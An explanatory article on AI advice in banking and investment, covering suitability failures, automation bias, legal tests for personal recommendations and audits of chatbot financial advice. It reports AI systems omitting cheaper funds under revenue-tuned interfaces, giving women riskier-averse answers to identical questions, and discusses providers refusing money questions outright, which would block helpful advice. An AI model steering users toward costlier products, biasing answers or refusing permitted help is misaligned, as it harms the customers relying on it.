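# Failures of AI advice in banking and investment: persuasive output, unclear recommendations and weak human override

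## How AI output enters a financial decision and where it can go wrong

AI advice in banking and investment is any output of an AI system that a customer or employee uses to choose a financial action, whether or not it legally counts as advice. The output may be a paragraph of text, a ranked list of funds, or a borrower's estimated probability of default. The user may be a saver with a general-purpose chatbot (one not built specifically to give financial advice, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini). The user may also be a member of a bank's frontline staff, meaning the advisers, bankers, call-centre agents and loan officers who deal with customers or individual cases.

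It is reasonable to want financial advice from AI, because human advice is expensive and most people go without it. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), a review that Sheldon Mills led for the UK's conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice. For most savers, the realistic alternative to an AI answer is a web search, a relative's opinion, or leaving the money where it is. But an AI answer can lead to a bad decision even when every sentence in it is true.

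### One question in five steps

Suppose a customer has £20,000 in a savings account that pays 3% a year, and she uses her bank's app to ask whether she should move the money into an investment fund. If she goes ahead, the process has five steps: she asks the question and supplies the facts, the AI produces an output, she or an adviser interprets it, the purchase is approved, and the transaction is carried out.

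AI advice can go wrong at the start if neither the customer nor the app raises a relevant fact. Suppose a customer asks an app about her savings and so doesn't mention that she owes £4,000 on a credit card at 24%. The app asks about her age, goals and attitude to risk, but not her debts. The card costs her £960 a year in interest, while £4,000 in her savings account earns £120. Using those savings to pay off the card would leave her about £840 a year better off, which no fund can promise. Every later step relies on an accurate but incomplete description of her. This is a failure of suitability, which means how well a recommendation fits the customer's aims, finances, knowledge and capacity for loss.

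**The output.** The app compares three of the bank's own funds, all of which track the same share index, and describes each correctly. It leaves out another provider's fund that tracks the same index for an annual charge of 0.1%, while the bank's cheapest charges 0.8%. On £20,000 the difference is £140 in the first year. Since the funds hold the same shares, the customer ends up with less in the more expensive one whether the market rises or falls. Economists call an option that is worse than an available alternative in every outcome a dominated choice. Buying the fund before paying off the card is a poor bet but not a dominated choice, because the fund might return more than 24% in an exceptional year. Such omissions may not be accidental. Mills warns that consumers may see only the options an AI system has selected, and that an interface tuned for revenue could discourage switching or play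 down exclusions.

The AI's answer ranks one fund first, calls it the best match for the customer's goals and gives tidy reasons. The ranking doesn't show how close the other funds came or how little the system knew about her. Overreliance means following AI output when it is wrong and one's own judgement or a check would have done better. A customer who follows a sound answer without thinking may be careless, but she has not over-relied on it. Neither has one who follows a bad answer that no reasonable check would have exposed.

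Suppose a bank requires an adviser to sign before a customer's order goes through. He has the AI's answer, a summary of the customer's file and a queue of other cases, and he signs. His approval may reflect automation bias, the tendency of people who supervise a system to accept its output and overlook its errors, but one hurried signature does not prove it because a tendency only shows over many cases. The adviser could instead have made an override, a human decision to change or reject an AI output before it takes effect. A wrongful override replaces a correct output with a wrong one, so a bank cannot tell whether its reviewers help just by counting overrides.

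**The transaction.** At the confirmation screen, the customer hesitates and types that she will need most of the money for a house deposit next spring. Her message should stop the order, or at least bring in someone who can think about it. If the screen offers only "confirm" and "cancel", she has no route to a specialist. The process lacks escalation, which is the transfer of a case from the AI system or a first reviewer to someone with more authority, time or knowledge. Unlike an override, escalation leaves the decision open. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm, held up as an example by the regulator, that keeps a live list of signs of vulnerability. Its chatbot uses the list to flag customers who may need a human adviser, but this method can only detect signs that someone thought to include.

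Nobody in this story encountered a hallucination, which the glossary of the Mills review defines as an answer that sounds plausible but is false, unsupported or invented. Examples would be a fund that does not exist, or a stated charge of 0.1% for a fund that really charges 0.8%. Anyone with the fund's documents can check a stated charge, but no document shows which question nobody asked. All five failures could therefore happen with a system that never invented a fact.

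Whether the bank may produce the ranking at all is a separate question. In the EU and the UK, a personal recommendation is, roughly, advice to a particular person about a particular investment transaction, presented as suitable for that person or based on their circumstances. Guidance is information or general help that stops short of this. The recommendation boundary separates output that informs from output that recommends an action. The regulatory perimeter instead separates activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation from those that do not. The customer could ask her bank's app and a general-purpose chatbot the same question and get much the same answer, but have quite different protection.

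### From producing to checking

A system's design partly determines how many of the five steps a person still carries out. Mills describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the human's remaining role. He takes the scheme from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). An agent here is an AI system that can take actions through software tools as well as produce text. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without the user's involvement. They treat it as independent of ability, so the same model with the same tools could operate at any level.

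The examples below are Mills's own, from the front office, the part of a firm that deals with customers and investments.

| Level | Human's role | Front-office example | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An adviser uses AI to summarise a fact-find (the record of a client's circumstances) or to draft a suitability letter | Produces the recommendation, with help |
| 2 | Collaborator | A customer and a chatbot build a budget or savings plan step by step | Shares the work and refines it |
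| 3 | Consultant | AI compares products across the market and recommends; an adviser directs and signs off | Guides, questions and chooses |
| 4 | Approver | An AI agent carries out savings switches; the customer authorises each step | Agrees or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | A money-management agent optimises balances and bill payments across providers; the customer monitors | Watches the results |

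At the "consultant" level, the human is the consultant, whom the system consults. In the original scheme, the agent plans and carries out the work while the user comments on it, possibly without being able to edit the output or take over. Mills describes this level in one place as "AI recommends, human decides" and in another as "AI leads, human gives guidance", which are different jobs. An adviser who decides has to weigh the fund against the alternatives, while one who gives guidance on someone else's plan may never see them. An adviser who signs off only has to find nothing wrong, which is close to being an approver. A bank that reports "the adviser decides" could mean any of these three roles.

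Mills writes that as autonomy rises, staff directly produce less of the output and their work becomes challenge, judgement and review. Reviewing a recommendation takes less time than building one, but may well be harder. An adviser who builds a recommendation from scratch has to work out what the customer can afford, and will probably find the credit card in the process. If the adviser only reviews a finished recommendation, they have to notice that the card is missing from a document that looks complete.

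Feng and colleagues ask how a designer could keep users at the approver level engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping". They think that level suits tasks with many decisions and low stakes, and they would keep the human as operator for expert work where mistakes have serious consequences. Mills similarly expects firms to automate routine, easily reversed actions and to put stronger controls on those that are high in value or material to the customer. The savings question fits awkwardly into that scheme, because the customer can easily sell a fund she has bought but may not get back the price she paid.

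Mills expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous, and the levels are not a forecast that every service will move towards the bottom of the table. They also don't capture every effect of adopting AI. When a firm adds AI to a loan assessment that was already automated, the human's role stays the same, so autonomy barely changes by this measure, even if the new model greatly changes who gets a loan.

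### Text and scores

That loan assessment comes from a predictive scoring model, an older type of system that provides much of the evidence on how bank staff work with AI. Such a model takes a defined set of facts about an applicant, such as income and repayment history, and returns a number. In lending, the number is usually an estimate *p* of the probability that the borrower will default. The bank must set a threshold to turn this estimate into a decision. If a repaid loan earns the bank £600 and a defaulted one loses it £5,400, the loan makes money on average when (1 − *p*) × 600 is greater than *p* × 5,400, that is, when *p* is below 0.10.

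An applicant with a score of 0.08 therefore gets the loan. If the model is well calibrated, about eight in every hundred such applicants will default, but the loan officer cannot tell from the score which eight. So a default does not show that the score was wrong, and a loan officer who turned down one of the eight may have been perceptive or lucky. Over thousands of loans, though, the bank can compare the number of defaults with the predictions.

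Generative AI produces text or other content in response to an open question. It usually rests on a foundation model, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks, including some they didn't originally plan for. Mills contrasts this with older models, many of which had one well-defined task and behaved predictably once in use. A generative model may answer similar questions differently when the wording or context changes, and the firm may be unable to reconstruct why. Nor can the firm judge the answers by counting outcomes, as a lender counts defaults, because a fund's later performance doesn't show whether the advice to buy it was sound. The recommendation may have been reasonable even if the fund falls 10% in its first year, and a gain wouldn't excuse the failure to ask about debts. Evaluators therefore need an outside standard, which might be suitability, the absence of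 dominated choices or an expert's opinion.

A score is a bare number that the loan officer must interpret, while generated text also gives reasons for its answer. Those reasons may persuade people even when they don't explain how the model produced the answer. A finding about loan officers and scores may also apply to savers and chatbots, but that needs separate evidence.

Firms use both kinds of AI. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 73% of traditional financial institutions reported using classical machine learning, which includes most scoring models, and 75% reported using generative AI. The most common uses are mostly internal, such as process automation and software engineering. Among uses closer to a customer's decision, the Centre found that 74% of firms used AI for customer support and 54% for credit risk modelling.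 In the UK, generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported to the Bank of England and the FCA, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary. Most of the agents in use supported decisions that people then made and carried out, and only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Inside banks, then, a person usually decides whether to act on the output, so the result depends heavily on how that person handles it.

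### What each kind of evidence can establish

Legal tests and decided cases establish how the law classifies an AI output and who is responsible for it, but they don't show how often people act on such output or what it costs them when they do.

Auditors ask an AI system a fixed set of questions and grade its answers, so audits provide evidence about the first two steps of the savings case. A good audit can show how often a system fails to ask about debts or leaves out the cheaper fund, but not whether a reader would have believed the answer. The results may not hold for other questions or later versions of the model, and models change quickly.

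Measuring how advice affects customers' choices requires experiments. When researchers randomly assign customers to different advice, or to different wordings of the same advice, a difference in what the customers choose is an effect of the advice or its wording. Experiments on reviewers test the approval step. Researchers plant errors whose correct answers are known and count how many people catch them. This is the cleanest way to measure overreliance and wrongful overrides separately, because identifying either one requires knowing who was right. Both designs are limited because participants often play for small sums, with no real savings at stake.

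Field studies of bankers and loan officers involve real money and real workloads, but their findings are less certain. A bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether that applicant would have repaid, so researchers can't check whether some overrides were correct. Staff may also have chosen to use the AI tool, so a gap between users and non-users could come entirely from differences between the people.

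Surveys measure what people and firms say about themselves. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance acknowledges that its respondents took part voluntarily, that firms keen on AI may have been more likely to answer, that nobody independently verified the replies, and that a single round of questions cannot show that AI caused anything. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) similarly cautions that the British figures describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. A well-documented case of harm proves that a failure can happen, but it cannot show how often without a count of the customers who asked the same question and were fine.

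Finally, supervisory rules and guidance show what regulators expect of firms. A rule that an adviser must review each recommendation establishes that the adviser should sign it, but only the experiments and field studies can show whether the adviser read it before signing.

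## When the law treats an output as a recommendation

A few words in the answer she gets can determine whether the customer with £20,000 has any protection. If her bank's app makes her a personal recommendation, the bank must first find out about her income, assets and regular commitments, and a bank that did this properly would discover the credit card. If the app only gives her information, the bank has no such duty. Lawmakers drew this line with human advisers, brochures and newspapers in mind, and it was usually fairly clear whether these were giving information or a personal recommendation, but a chatbot can give a definition in one message and something very like advice in the next.

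### Four versions of the line

The EU's main investment-services law, MiFID II (Directive 2014/65/EU), defines investment advice as providing personal recommendations about transactions in financial instruments. Under Article 9 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, a recommendation is personal if it meets three conditions. It must be made to an actual or potential investor, or an investor's agent. It must propose a step such as buying, selling or holding a particular instrument. The firm must also either present it as suitable for that person or base it on their circumstances. A recommendation issued only to the public doesn't count, but advice sent over the internet can count if it addresses a specific person.

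A recommendation is personal if it is either presented as suitable for the customer or based on her circumstances. A firm that tells a customer a fund suits her has made a personal recommendation, even if it knows nothing about her. A system that picks a fund using her age and savings has also made one, even if it doesn't present the fund as suitable for her.

A personal recommendation must name a particular instrument, which excludes a lot of advice. An app that tells a customer to move all her savings into shares probably determines most of the risk she will take, but it has not made a personal recommendation because it has named no instrument. The firm must still treat her fairly and not mislead her.

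The UK kept almost the same definition after it left the EU, but it also has a wider test in Article 53 of the Regulated Activities Order, which helps to define which activities are regulated. That test covers advice to an investor on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. Since 2018, most authorised firms have come under the narrower test of a personal recommendation, while the wider test still applies to anyone without authorisation. This matters for chatbots because, on paper, an unauthorised company's output can count as regulated advice when the same output from a bank might not.

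The FCA's perimeter guidance separates information, which consists of facts and figures, from advice, which needs an element of opinion. But in *Rubenstein v HSBC* (2011), the High Court in London held that information can amount to advice if someone has selected it using a value judgement, so that it tends to influence the recipient's decision. This reasoning could apply to language models, because they select facts in every answer they give.

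Since April 2026 the UK has also had targeted support, a category between guidance and a personal recommendation. An authorised firm with the right permission defines a group of customers who share certain characteristics and a financial need. It works out a suggestion that suits the group and offers it to people who fit. For example, it might suggest a diversified fund to people under 40 who hold more than a year's spending in cash and have no expensive debts. The firm doesn't have to assess everything about each customer, so customers' protection depends heavily on how well it defines the group. In this example, it would still have to ask about credit card debt. Mills expects targeted support to reach people who do not take traditional advice, but notes that its recommendations remain general.

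American rules have no list of elements like the one in Article 9. Under Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2019, a broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending a security or an investment strategy that involves securities. The SEC declined to define "recommendation" and said that whether a broker has made one depends on the facts and circumstances. It relied on guidance from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body. Under that guidance, a message is more likely to be a recommendation if someone could reasonably view it as a "call to action" that would influence an investor to trade, or if the broker tailors it closely to one customer or a targeted group.

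Under section 766B of Australia's Corporations Act, financial product advice is a recommendation or statement of opinion that is intended to influence a decision about a financial product or class of products, or that could reasonably be seen as intended to do so. The advice is personal if the provider has considered one or more of the person's objectives, financial situation and needs, or if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have done so. All other financial product advice is general. A firm that gives general advice to retail customers must include a warning, but it has no duty to act in each customer's best interests. Because the Act covers classes of products, telling a customer to move her savings into shares could count as personal advice, even if the firm considered only one of her objectives.

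### Five replies to one saver

Suppose the customer writes that she is 34, has £20,000 in savings and can accept some risk, and asks whether to put the money in a fund. The table shows the result of applying each test to five possible replies. The entries are for replies sent by a firm that the relevant rules cover, except in the column for the wider UK test, which concerns unauthorised companies. No court has ruled on these replies, and a lawyer could dispute several of the entries.

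| Reply | EU and UK personal recommendation | Wider UK test | US recommendation | Australian personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fact: "Fund A tracks a world share index and charges 0.1% a year." | No | No | No | No |
| Comparison: "Funds A and B track the same index. On £20,000, B would cost you £140 more in the first year." | Probably not | Possibly | Probably not | Possibly |
| Filtered list: "These four funds charge less than 0.3%." | Depends who chose the filter | Depends who chose the filter | Depends who chose the filter | Depends who chose the filter |
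| "People like you": "Many people in their thirties with savings like yours choose Fund A." | Probably, unless it qualifies as targeted support in the UK | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Instruction: "At your age, and with your attitude to risk, you should buy Fund A." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The plain fact and the instruction are easy to classify. The comparison is harder, although it is true and she can check it against the funds' documents. Fund B is a dominated choice, so a reader who has seen the comparison hardly needs to be told which fund to prefer. Under Article 9 it is probably still not a recommendation, because she may sensibly buy neither. Under *Rubenstein*, a court might ask why the app picked those two funds and compared their charges. In Australia, a court would first have to decide whether the comparison expressed an opinion. If it did, the £140 figure would make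 it easy to argue that the app had taken her financial situation into account. It would be a pity if a bank left the figure out for that reason, because it is the most useful number in any of the five replies.

The same four names in a filtered list may or may not amount to a recommendation, depending on how the app chose them. Under the FCA's guidance on questions that firms ask before a sale, what matters is whether the process only helps customers find products with features they regard as important, and whether customers would see it that way. If the customer asked for funds that charge less than 0.3%, the app has acted as a search tool. If the app selected for low charges and a certain level of risk because she is 34, its list reflects a judgement about what suits her. FINRA's predecessor took much the same view in its 2001 guidance on online tools. It did not treat a screening tool's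 results as a recommendation when customers set the criteria, but it did when a tool took in a customer's goals and returned a list of particular securities. A language model can add criteria that nobody asked for, and its list may not show this.

The "people like you" reply gives a statistic about other people, but the customer would naturally infer that the fund it names would suit her, because it describes her as similar to those who bought it. American brokers cannot avoid making a recommendation just by addressing a group, because tailoring a message to a targeted group also counts towards its being one. In the UK, a similar message could be targeted support if the firm has permission and has designed both the group and the suggestion beforehand. A chatbot that makes up the group while writing its reply does not meet the design condition.

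The advice she most needs is to pay off the credit card first, which none of the five replies tells her. That advice names no investment, so none of these tests would normally treat it as investment advice. In the UK it may fall under a different regulated activity, debt counselling, which covers advice to a borrower about paying off a debt under a credit agreement. A bank with permission to recommend her a fund could therefore need separate permission to tell her to pay off the card first. Mills points out that the problem of separating advice from guidance arises equally in debt management, savings, pensions and mortgages, and that each area has its own rules. A customer's question to a chatbot can easily involve several of these areas.

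### How a conversation moves across

The table covers each reply separately. Suppose the bank has set up its app to compare the two funds without recommending either. The customer asks which fund the app would choose, and it replies that a lower charge leaves more for the investor. She mentions that she won't need the money for ten years, and it explains that a longer period gives share prices more time to recover from a fall. She asks whether Fund A would therefore be a sensible choice for her, and the app agrees.

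She now has a recommendation, though no single message looks much like the instruction in the table. The app's last answer might be one word long, and its meaning comes from her question and the facts she supplied earlier. A filter that checks each outgoing message for phrases such as "you should buy" would therefore find nothing. Under the 2001 guidance for American brokers, a series of communications can add up to a recommendation even if none of them would be one individually.

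Call centre staff usually notice when a customer is trying to get an opinion out of them, and can say that they are not allowed to give one. The app has to keep to the same limit however the customer rephrases the question. If it fails, the bank has made a recommendation, even though none of its staff decided to make one. The legal tests for a recommendation depend mainly on the content of a message and how its recipient would reasonably take it, and hardly at all on whether a manager approved it.

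Memory makes a cautious firm's position worse. Some chatbots carry over facts from earlier conversations, so a customer who asks only for a list of cheap funds may get one that reflects the salary she mentioned in March. She may think she is using a search tool when the system has taken her circumstances into account.

A bank can end the conversation at a fixed point, escalate the case to an adviser, or accept that the conversation has become advice and carry out a full suitability check. The last option protects the customer most but also costs the bank the most, so firms may prefer to end the conversation early.

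### A warning at the start of the call

Many firms hope that a chatbot's answers will not count as personal advice if it first warns users that nothing it says is personal advice. The leading case on such warnings, the High Court of Australia's decision in *Westpac Securities Administration v ASIC* (2021), concerned phone calls made by human staff. Employees of two Westpac companies had called customers who held superannuation, the Australian form of pension saving, both with Westpac and with other providers. The regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), built its case on calls to 15 customers.

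Near the start of a call, the Westpac employee said the discussion would be general and would not take account of the customer's personal needs. The employee then asked what benefits the customer saw in combining the accounts. Customers tended to mention lower fees or the convenience of having everything in one place. The employee told them these were common reasons and offered to arrange the transfer immediately, at no charge. The campaign brought almost A$650 million into Westpac's funds.

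Westpac argued that this was general advice. It said that talking about lower fees was not personal because nearly everyone wants them, and that its staff had not weighed up anyone's circumstances as a proper adviser would. The judges unanimously disagreed. An objective is still a customer's own even if most other customers share it, and a provider can consider an objective by taking account of it, without evaluating it carefully. A customer who gives her reasons and then hears a proposal that addresses them might reasonably expect the caller to have taken those reasons into account. The opening warning did not remove that expectation.

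Westpac's staff had not investigated whether a transfer would leave these customers better off, for instance by comparing the fees and insurance in their other funds. Because the calls counted as personal advice, this failure breached the companies' duty to act in the customers' best interests.

Like the Westpac staff, chatbots often ask what the user wants, repeat it back approvingly and then offer something that meets it. If a bank's chatbot opens with "this is general information" and later writes "since you want lower fees, Fund A would be a good choice", the Westpac case gives strong reason to doubt that the opening line would protect the bank. The case also makes it harder to argue that a machine cannot "consider" anything, because a reasonable person's expectation is enough under the second part of the Australian test.

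The precedent binds only Australian courts, the calls were part of a sales campaign, and the judges did not decide that warnings never work. A chatbot would do more to change a customer's expectations if it repeated its warning beside each suggestion and listed there what it had not checked. But European supervisors take a similar view in their guidance. If a firm tells a client that a product would suit them, a disclaimer is unlikely to stop the message from counting as advice.

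### The same words from an unregulated source

If the customer asks a general-purpose chatbot instead of her bank and it tells her to buy Fund A, she has not received regulated advice in the FCA's view, even if the bank's app would use the same words. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit, but thinks a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it.

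She can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service if the bank's recommendation was unsuitable, but she has no such route for the chatbot's, and many users do not know this. She may still have some rights under general consumer law. Mills cites the Law Commission's 2025 finding that this law applies whatever the technology, but that how well it works can depend on the context and it may need reform.

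It is not entirely clear why general-purpose chatbots should be outside the regulatory perimeter. According to Legal 500, Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee on 13 October 2026 that tools giving general information, rather than an individualised recommendation, currently fall outside regulation altogether. That would cover a chatbot that states a plain fact and perhaps one that makes a comparison, but it does not seem to cover one that tells a 34-year-old with £20,000 which fund to buy. Mills accepts that general-purpose models may provide highly personalised recommendations while operating outside the perimeter.

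A better explanation may be the requirement that a company carry on the activity "by way of business", which Mills takes to mean continuously and for commercial purposes. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions is in business, but it can argue that its business is supplying a tool for tasks such as writing poems and fixing spreadsheets. It can also argue that, like a telephone company, it does not advise on investments, although a telephone company does not compose the answers its customers receive. Mills also describes the perimeter as covering activities whatever the technology, and on that basis it should not matter that the provider built the model for other uses. The wider test in Article 53 adds to the difficulty because it applies to unauthorised companies and does not require a personal recommendation.

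Fatchett argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the regulator's position deserves serious scrutiny. His argument has some merit on the wording of the Order. But a regulator has good reason to hesitate, because carrying on a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation is a criminal offence. If ordinary chatbot answers counted as a regulated activity, the providers might be committing that offence many times a day.

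The United States has a similar gap. Regulation Best Interest applies only to brokers. Others who advise on securities for pay may come under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, but the Act excludes publishers. In *Lowe v SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that this exclusion covered newsletters whose advice was not tailored to any client. The exclusion may not fit a chatbot's reply to one person about her own savings.

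The gap also affects regulated firms. A bank that fears making a personal recommendation may stop at the filtered list and avoid asking about the customer's circumstances, because using the answers would bring it closer to one. The general-purpose chatbot can tell her to "buy Fund A", also without asking about her debts, and its provider has no duty to make sure the advice is right. Regulated firms told Mills that they cannot offer the kind of personalised support that unregulated AI platforms can.

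### Whether to move the perimeter

Mills addressed this in the first of his seven recommendations to the FCA. He asked it to consider reviewing how people use general-purpose models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, with the review to be completed within three to six months of his July 2026 report. CNA's headline, *Britain should consider regulating AI models, FCA official says*, is fair, but this immediate proposal is more modest than it suggests. The review would examine how the boundary between advice and guidance operates in conversation, and how the "by way of business" test applies to general-purpose tools. The FCA would then amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the regulatory perimeter, which the government defines, or make no change.

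He also recommended steps short of full authorisation. One is to use the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can bring a specific activity under regulation without requiring every company that does it to become an authorised firm. In the longer term, he wants the FCA to seek direct powers under that regime and under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act.

The FCA has so far taken a lighter approach. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, described it in a speech at Bloomberg in London on 19 October 2026. *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that she asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" showing people how far they can rely on a model's output about money. COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated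 and unregulated financial advice* quotes her as saying the FCA's answer is "not simply to expand our remit, but to make the existing boundary clearer".

The request has no deadline, as EconoTimes notes, and she addressed it to companies that the FCA says it does not regulate. Six days earlier, Rathi had told MPs that the FCA was not yet asking for new powers and would first use the ones it has. He added that the regulatory perimeter for AI and advice may eventually have to change, but Legal 500 reports that he saw this as a question for society and Parliament that the FCA could not resolve alone.

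A disclaimer would correct a false belief about redress if users read it. Researchers would need to run experiments to find out whether it would change what users do with the advice. It would not make the chatbot ask about a credit card. If every provider adopted the same wording, the disclaimer would appear above both sound comparisons of charges and reckless tips, so it would not help users tell them apart.

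The main argument for extending the perimeter is that duties should apply to whoever influences the customer's decision. If a message would need a suitability check when a bank sends it, the customer still needs that check when a technology company sends it. Mills adds that providers may introduce referral fees, paid placement and preferential routing of customers, and that activity much like regulated selling could become established before oversight adapts. Waiting is also risky because extending the perimeter can take years. PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026) reports Rathi's comment in June that buy now, pay later lenders took around six years to come within the perimeter.

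The argument against requiring authorisation is that a provider might respond by stopping its chatbot from answering questions about money. It could not easily allow the helpful part of a conversation and block the rest, because the customer's follow-up questions do much to turn information into advice. The safe course would be to refuse early, which would also block the comparison that saves her £140 a year and the reminder about her card. People who already have an adviser would lose little. Mills sees real promise in general-purpose models for people who cannot get traditional advice, because the models could give them individual help, while targeted support would serve them only as members of a group.

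We can only guess how far providers would retreat from answering financial questions. They might build a separate, authorised service for them, as a bank would. But the risk of a retreat is serious enough to count against requiring full authorisation for every chatbot that discusses funds. It is a much weaker objection to rules on particular conduct. A provider that takes a fee for placing one fund above another has a conflict of interest, which it can disclose or give up while still explaining what an index fund is. The Designated Activities Regime looks better suited to such rules than a general extension of the regulatory perimeter.

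Existing law covers some of this conduct. On 30 October 2026 the FCA and three other British regulators issued a joint statement on personal AI agents, which make purchases or deal with businesses on a user's behalf. Legal 500 reports that the regulators expect businesses to consider how to disclose commercial interests that influence an agent's recommendations, who is accountable, and how users obtain redress. The regulators also said that existing legal frameworks apply and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

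The gap could also narrow if regulated firms had more freedom to help. Mills suggests that the FCA might later adjust targeted support or other measures so that firms can use AI to give more individual recommendations, provided that the systems become more capable and the risk of error falls. A bank could then ask the customer about her debts and use the answer. It would have a duty to treat her well, and she could complain to an ombudsman. The case for giving banks that freedom depends on how often the systems get such questions right.

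## What audits of AI financial advice find

Several audits have tried to measure how often AI systems give correct financial advice. Two competent advisers could recommend different portfolios to the same customer without either being wrong, so the audits disagree partly because researchers chose different standards for a correct answer.

### Advice for a simulated lifetime

AI advice looks best when judged against life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save and invest. The theory assumes that a person wants fairly steady spending even though her income varies. She should therefore save while she earns, keep a reserve for periods without work, and spend her savings in retirement. She chooses her spending *c* in each year *t* to maximise the expected total of β^*t* × *u*(*c*), where *u*(*c*) is the value she gets from that spending. Each extra pound adds less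 value as spending rises, so an extra £1,000 is worth more to her in a lean year than in a good one. The discount factor β is the weight she gives to next year relative to this year, normally a little below 1.

The theory also gives a reason to hold fewer shares as you get older. A young worker's future wages are a large asset, and they behave somewhat like a bond because they don't usually fall when share prices do. Suppose a worker should hold 30% of her total wealth in shares. At 25 she has £20,000 saved and future wages worth £500,000 today. Her target is £156,000, which is more than she has saved, so all her savings should go into shares. At 60 she has £300,000 saved and £100,000 of wages to come, so her target is £120,000, or 40% of her savings.

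Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, used this theory to grade GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, both from late 2025. They had about 1,000 American adults write three messages to a chatbot, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. The financial descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount.

The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to 89. For each year of each life, they took the messages of someone with a similar age, income and employment status, replaced the figures with the simulated person's, and asked the model for advice in 200 words or fewer. A smaller model turned the advice into dollar amounts. The simulation applied a year of random wages and market returns before the next question.

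In one example, a 22-year-old who earns $29,480 and has no savings asks for a fairly safe way to start investing. GPT-5.2 recommends an emergency fund and a cheap index fund. It also recommends paying off any expensive debt, especially credit cards, before investing, although the user hadn't mentioned debt. The customer with £20,000 and a credit card needed the same advice about debt.

If people followed the main model's advice all their lives, over 99% of them would own shares at some point, whereas a third of the survey's respondents own none. Shares would make up about 65% of savings on average, and less after 45. Nearly everyone would have a reserve by 30, while more than a fifth of respondents in every age group have under $10,000. Individual companies' shares, gold and cryptocurrency would make up only a few per cent of savings.

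These results are good, and they weren't guaranteed, because developers don't train these models to improve household finances. But the study compares the advice with what people do now, which is easy to improve on. A leaflet that said "save 15% of your pay and buy an index fund" might do so too. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports de Silva's view that AI is better than asking friends and family or doing a simple internet search, but the study tested neither. It also assumed that people would follow the advice exactly, so it cannot show whether anyone would.

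The advice followed the theory less closely in its details. About 30% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. More than 85% of the recommended withdrawals in retirement followed the "4% rule", a rule of thumb for not running out of money, although the optimal plan almost never called for withdrawals that small. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half and so did their recommended spending, even if they had plenty of savings, so the reserves they had built on the models' advice went largely unused. To reproduce this advice, the researchers had to set β at 1.044, which describes someone who cares more about next year's spending than this year's.

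GPT-5.2 gave better advice when the researchers replaced ordinary questions with a long prompt that described the person's full circumstances, stated the expected returns, and asked for advice of a professional standard. With this prompt, β fell to a more ordinary 0.99, and only 8.8% of withdrawals stayed at or below 4%.

Differences in how people write also led to differences in wealth. Advice given in reply to messages from people with low financial literacy led to about $46,000 less wealth by age 60 than advice given to people with high literacy. The gap was about $100,000 between people who had never used AI for financial advice and those who had. Advice given in reply to women's messages led to about $60,000 less than advice given to men, because it put 3.5 percentage points less into risky assets.

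Choukhmane and colleagues tested whether the gender gap came from the questions or the answers by randomly adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. Prompts written by women led to 0.92 points less in risky assets, regardless of the label. The "woman" label reduced the share by another 0.54 points for prompts by both men and women. About two-thirds of the total 1.46-point gap therefore came from different questions, and one-third from different answers to the same question.

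That split may not hold for the full gap of 3.5 points, since people who mention their gender may write differently in other ways. It also doesn't prove that the model was biased, because women may on average prefer less risk and the model's guess may be reasonable. But a customer who has described her own attitude to risk doesn't need a portfolio based on what women prefer on average.

The benchmark also leaves out debt and fund fees, which both mattered to the customer with £20,000. The simulated people cannot borrow, so the scoring neither rewarded advice to pay off a credit card nor penalised its absence. The researchers sorted recommended funds into broad classes, so a fund charging 0.8% counted the same as one charging 0.1%, and their method could not have detected advice to buy a fund when an otherwise identical one charged less.

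### Which facts change the answer

*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, April 2026) examines how much a model's advice depends on each fact about the customer. The study covered GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and three sizes of GPT-5.4, from early 2026. The researchers invented 1,000 clients, each with an age, income, savings, debts, dependants, investment timeline and stated risk tolerance, among other traits. Each model then divided each client's portfolio among 20 products. The traits varied almost independently, so the researchers could tell which ones affected the allocation.

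They fitted a statistical model that predicted the allocations from the profiles, and calculated each trait's fraction of the predictive weight. They then summed the squares of these fractions, which gives 1 if one trait has all the weight and close to 0 if many traits have equal weight. For GPT-4o's allocation to stocks, the total was 0.78. Stated risk tolerance had 88% of the weight, which contributed about 0.77 (0.88 squared) to that total. Everything else about the client made very little difference. In the full-sized GPT-5.4, risk tolerance had 55% of the weight.

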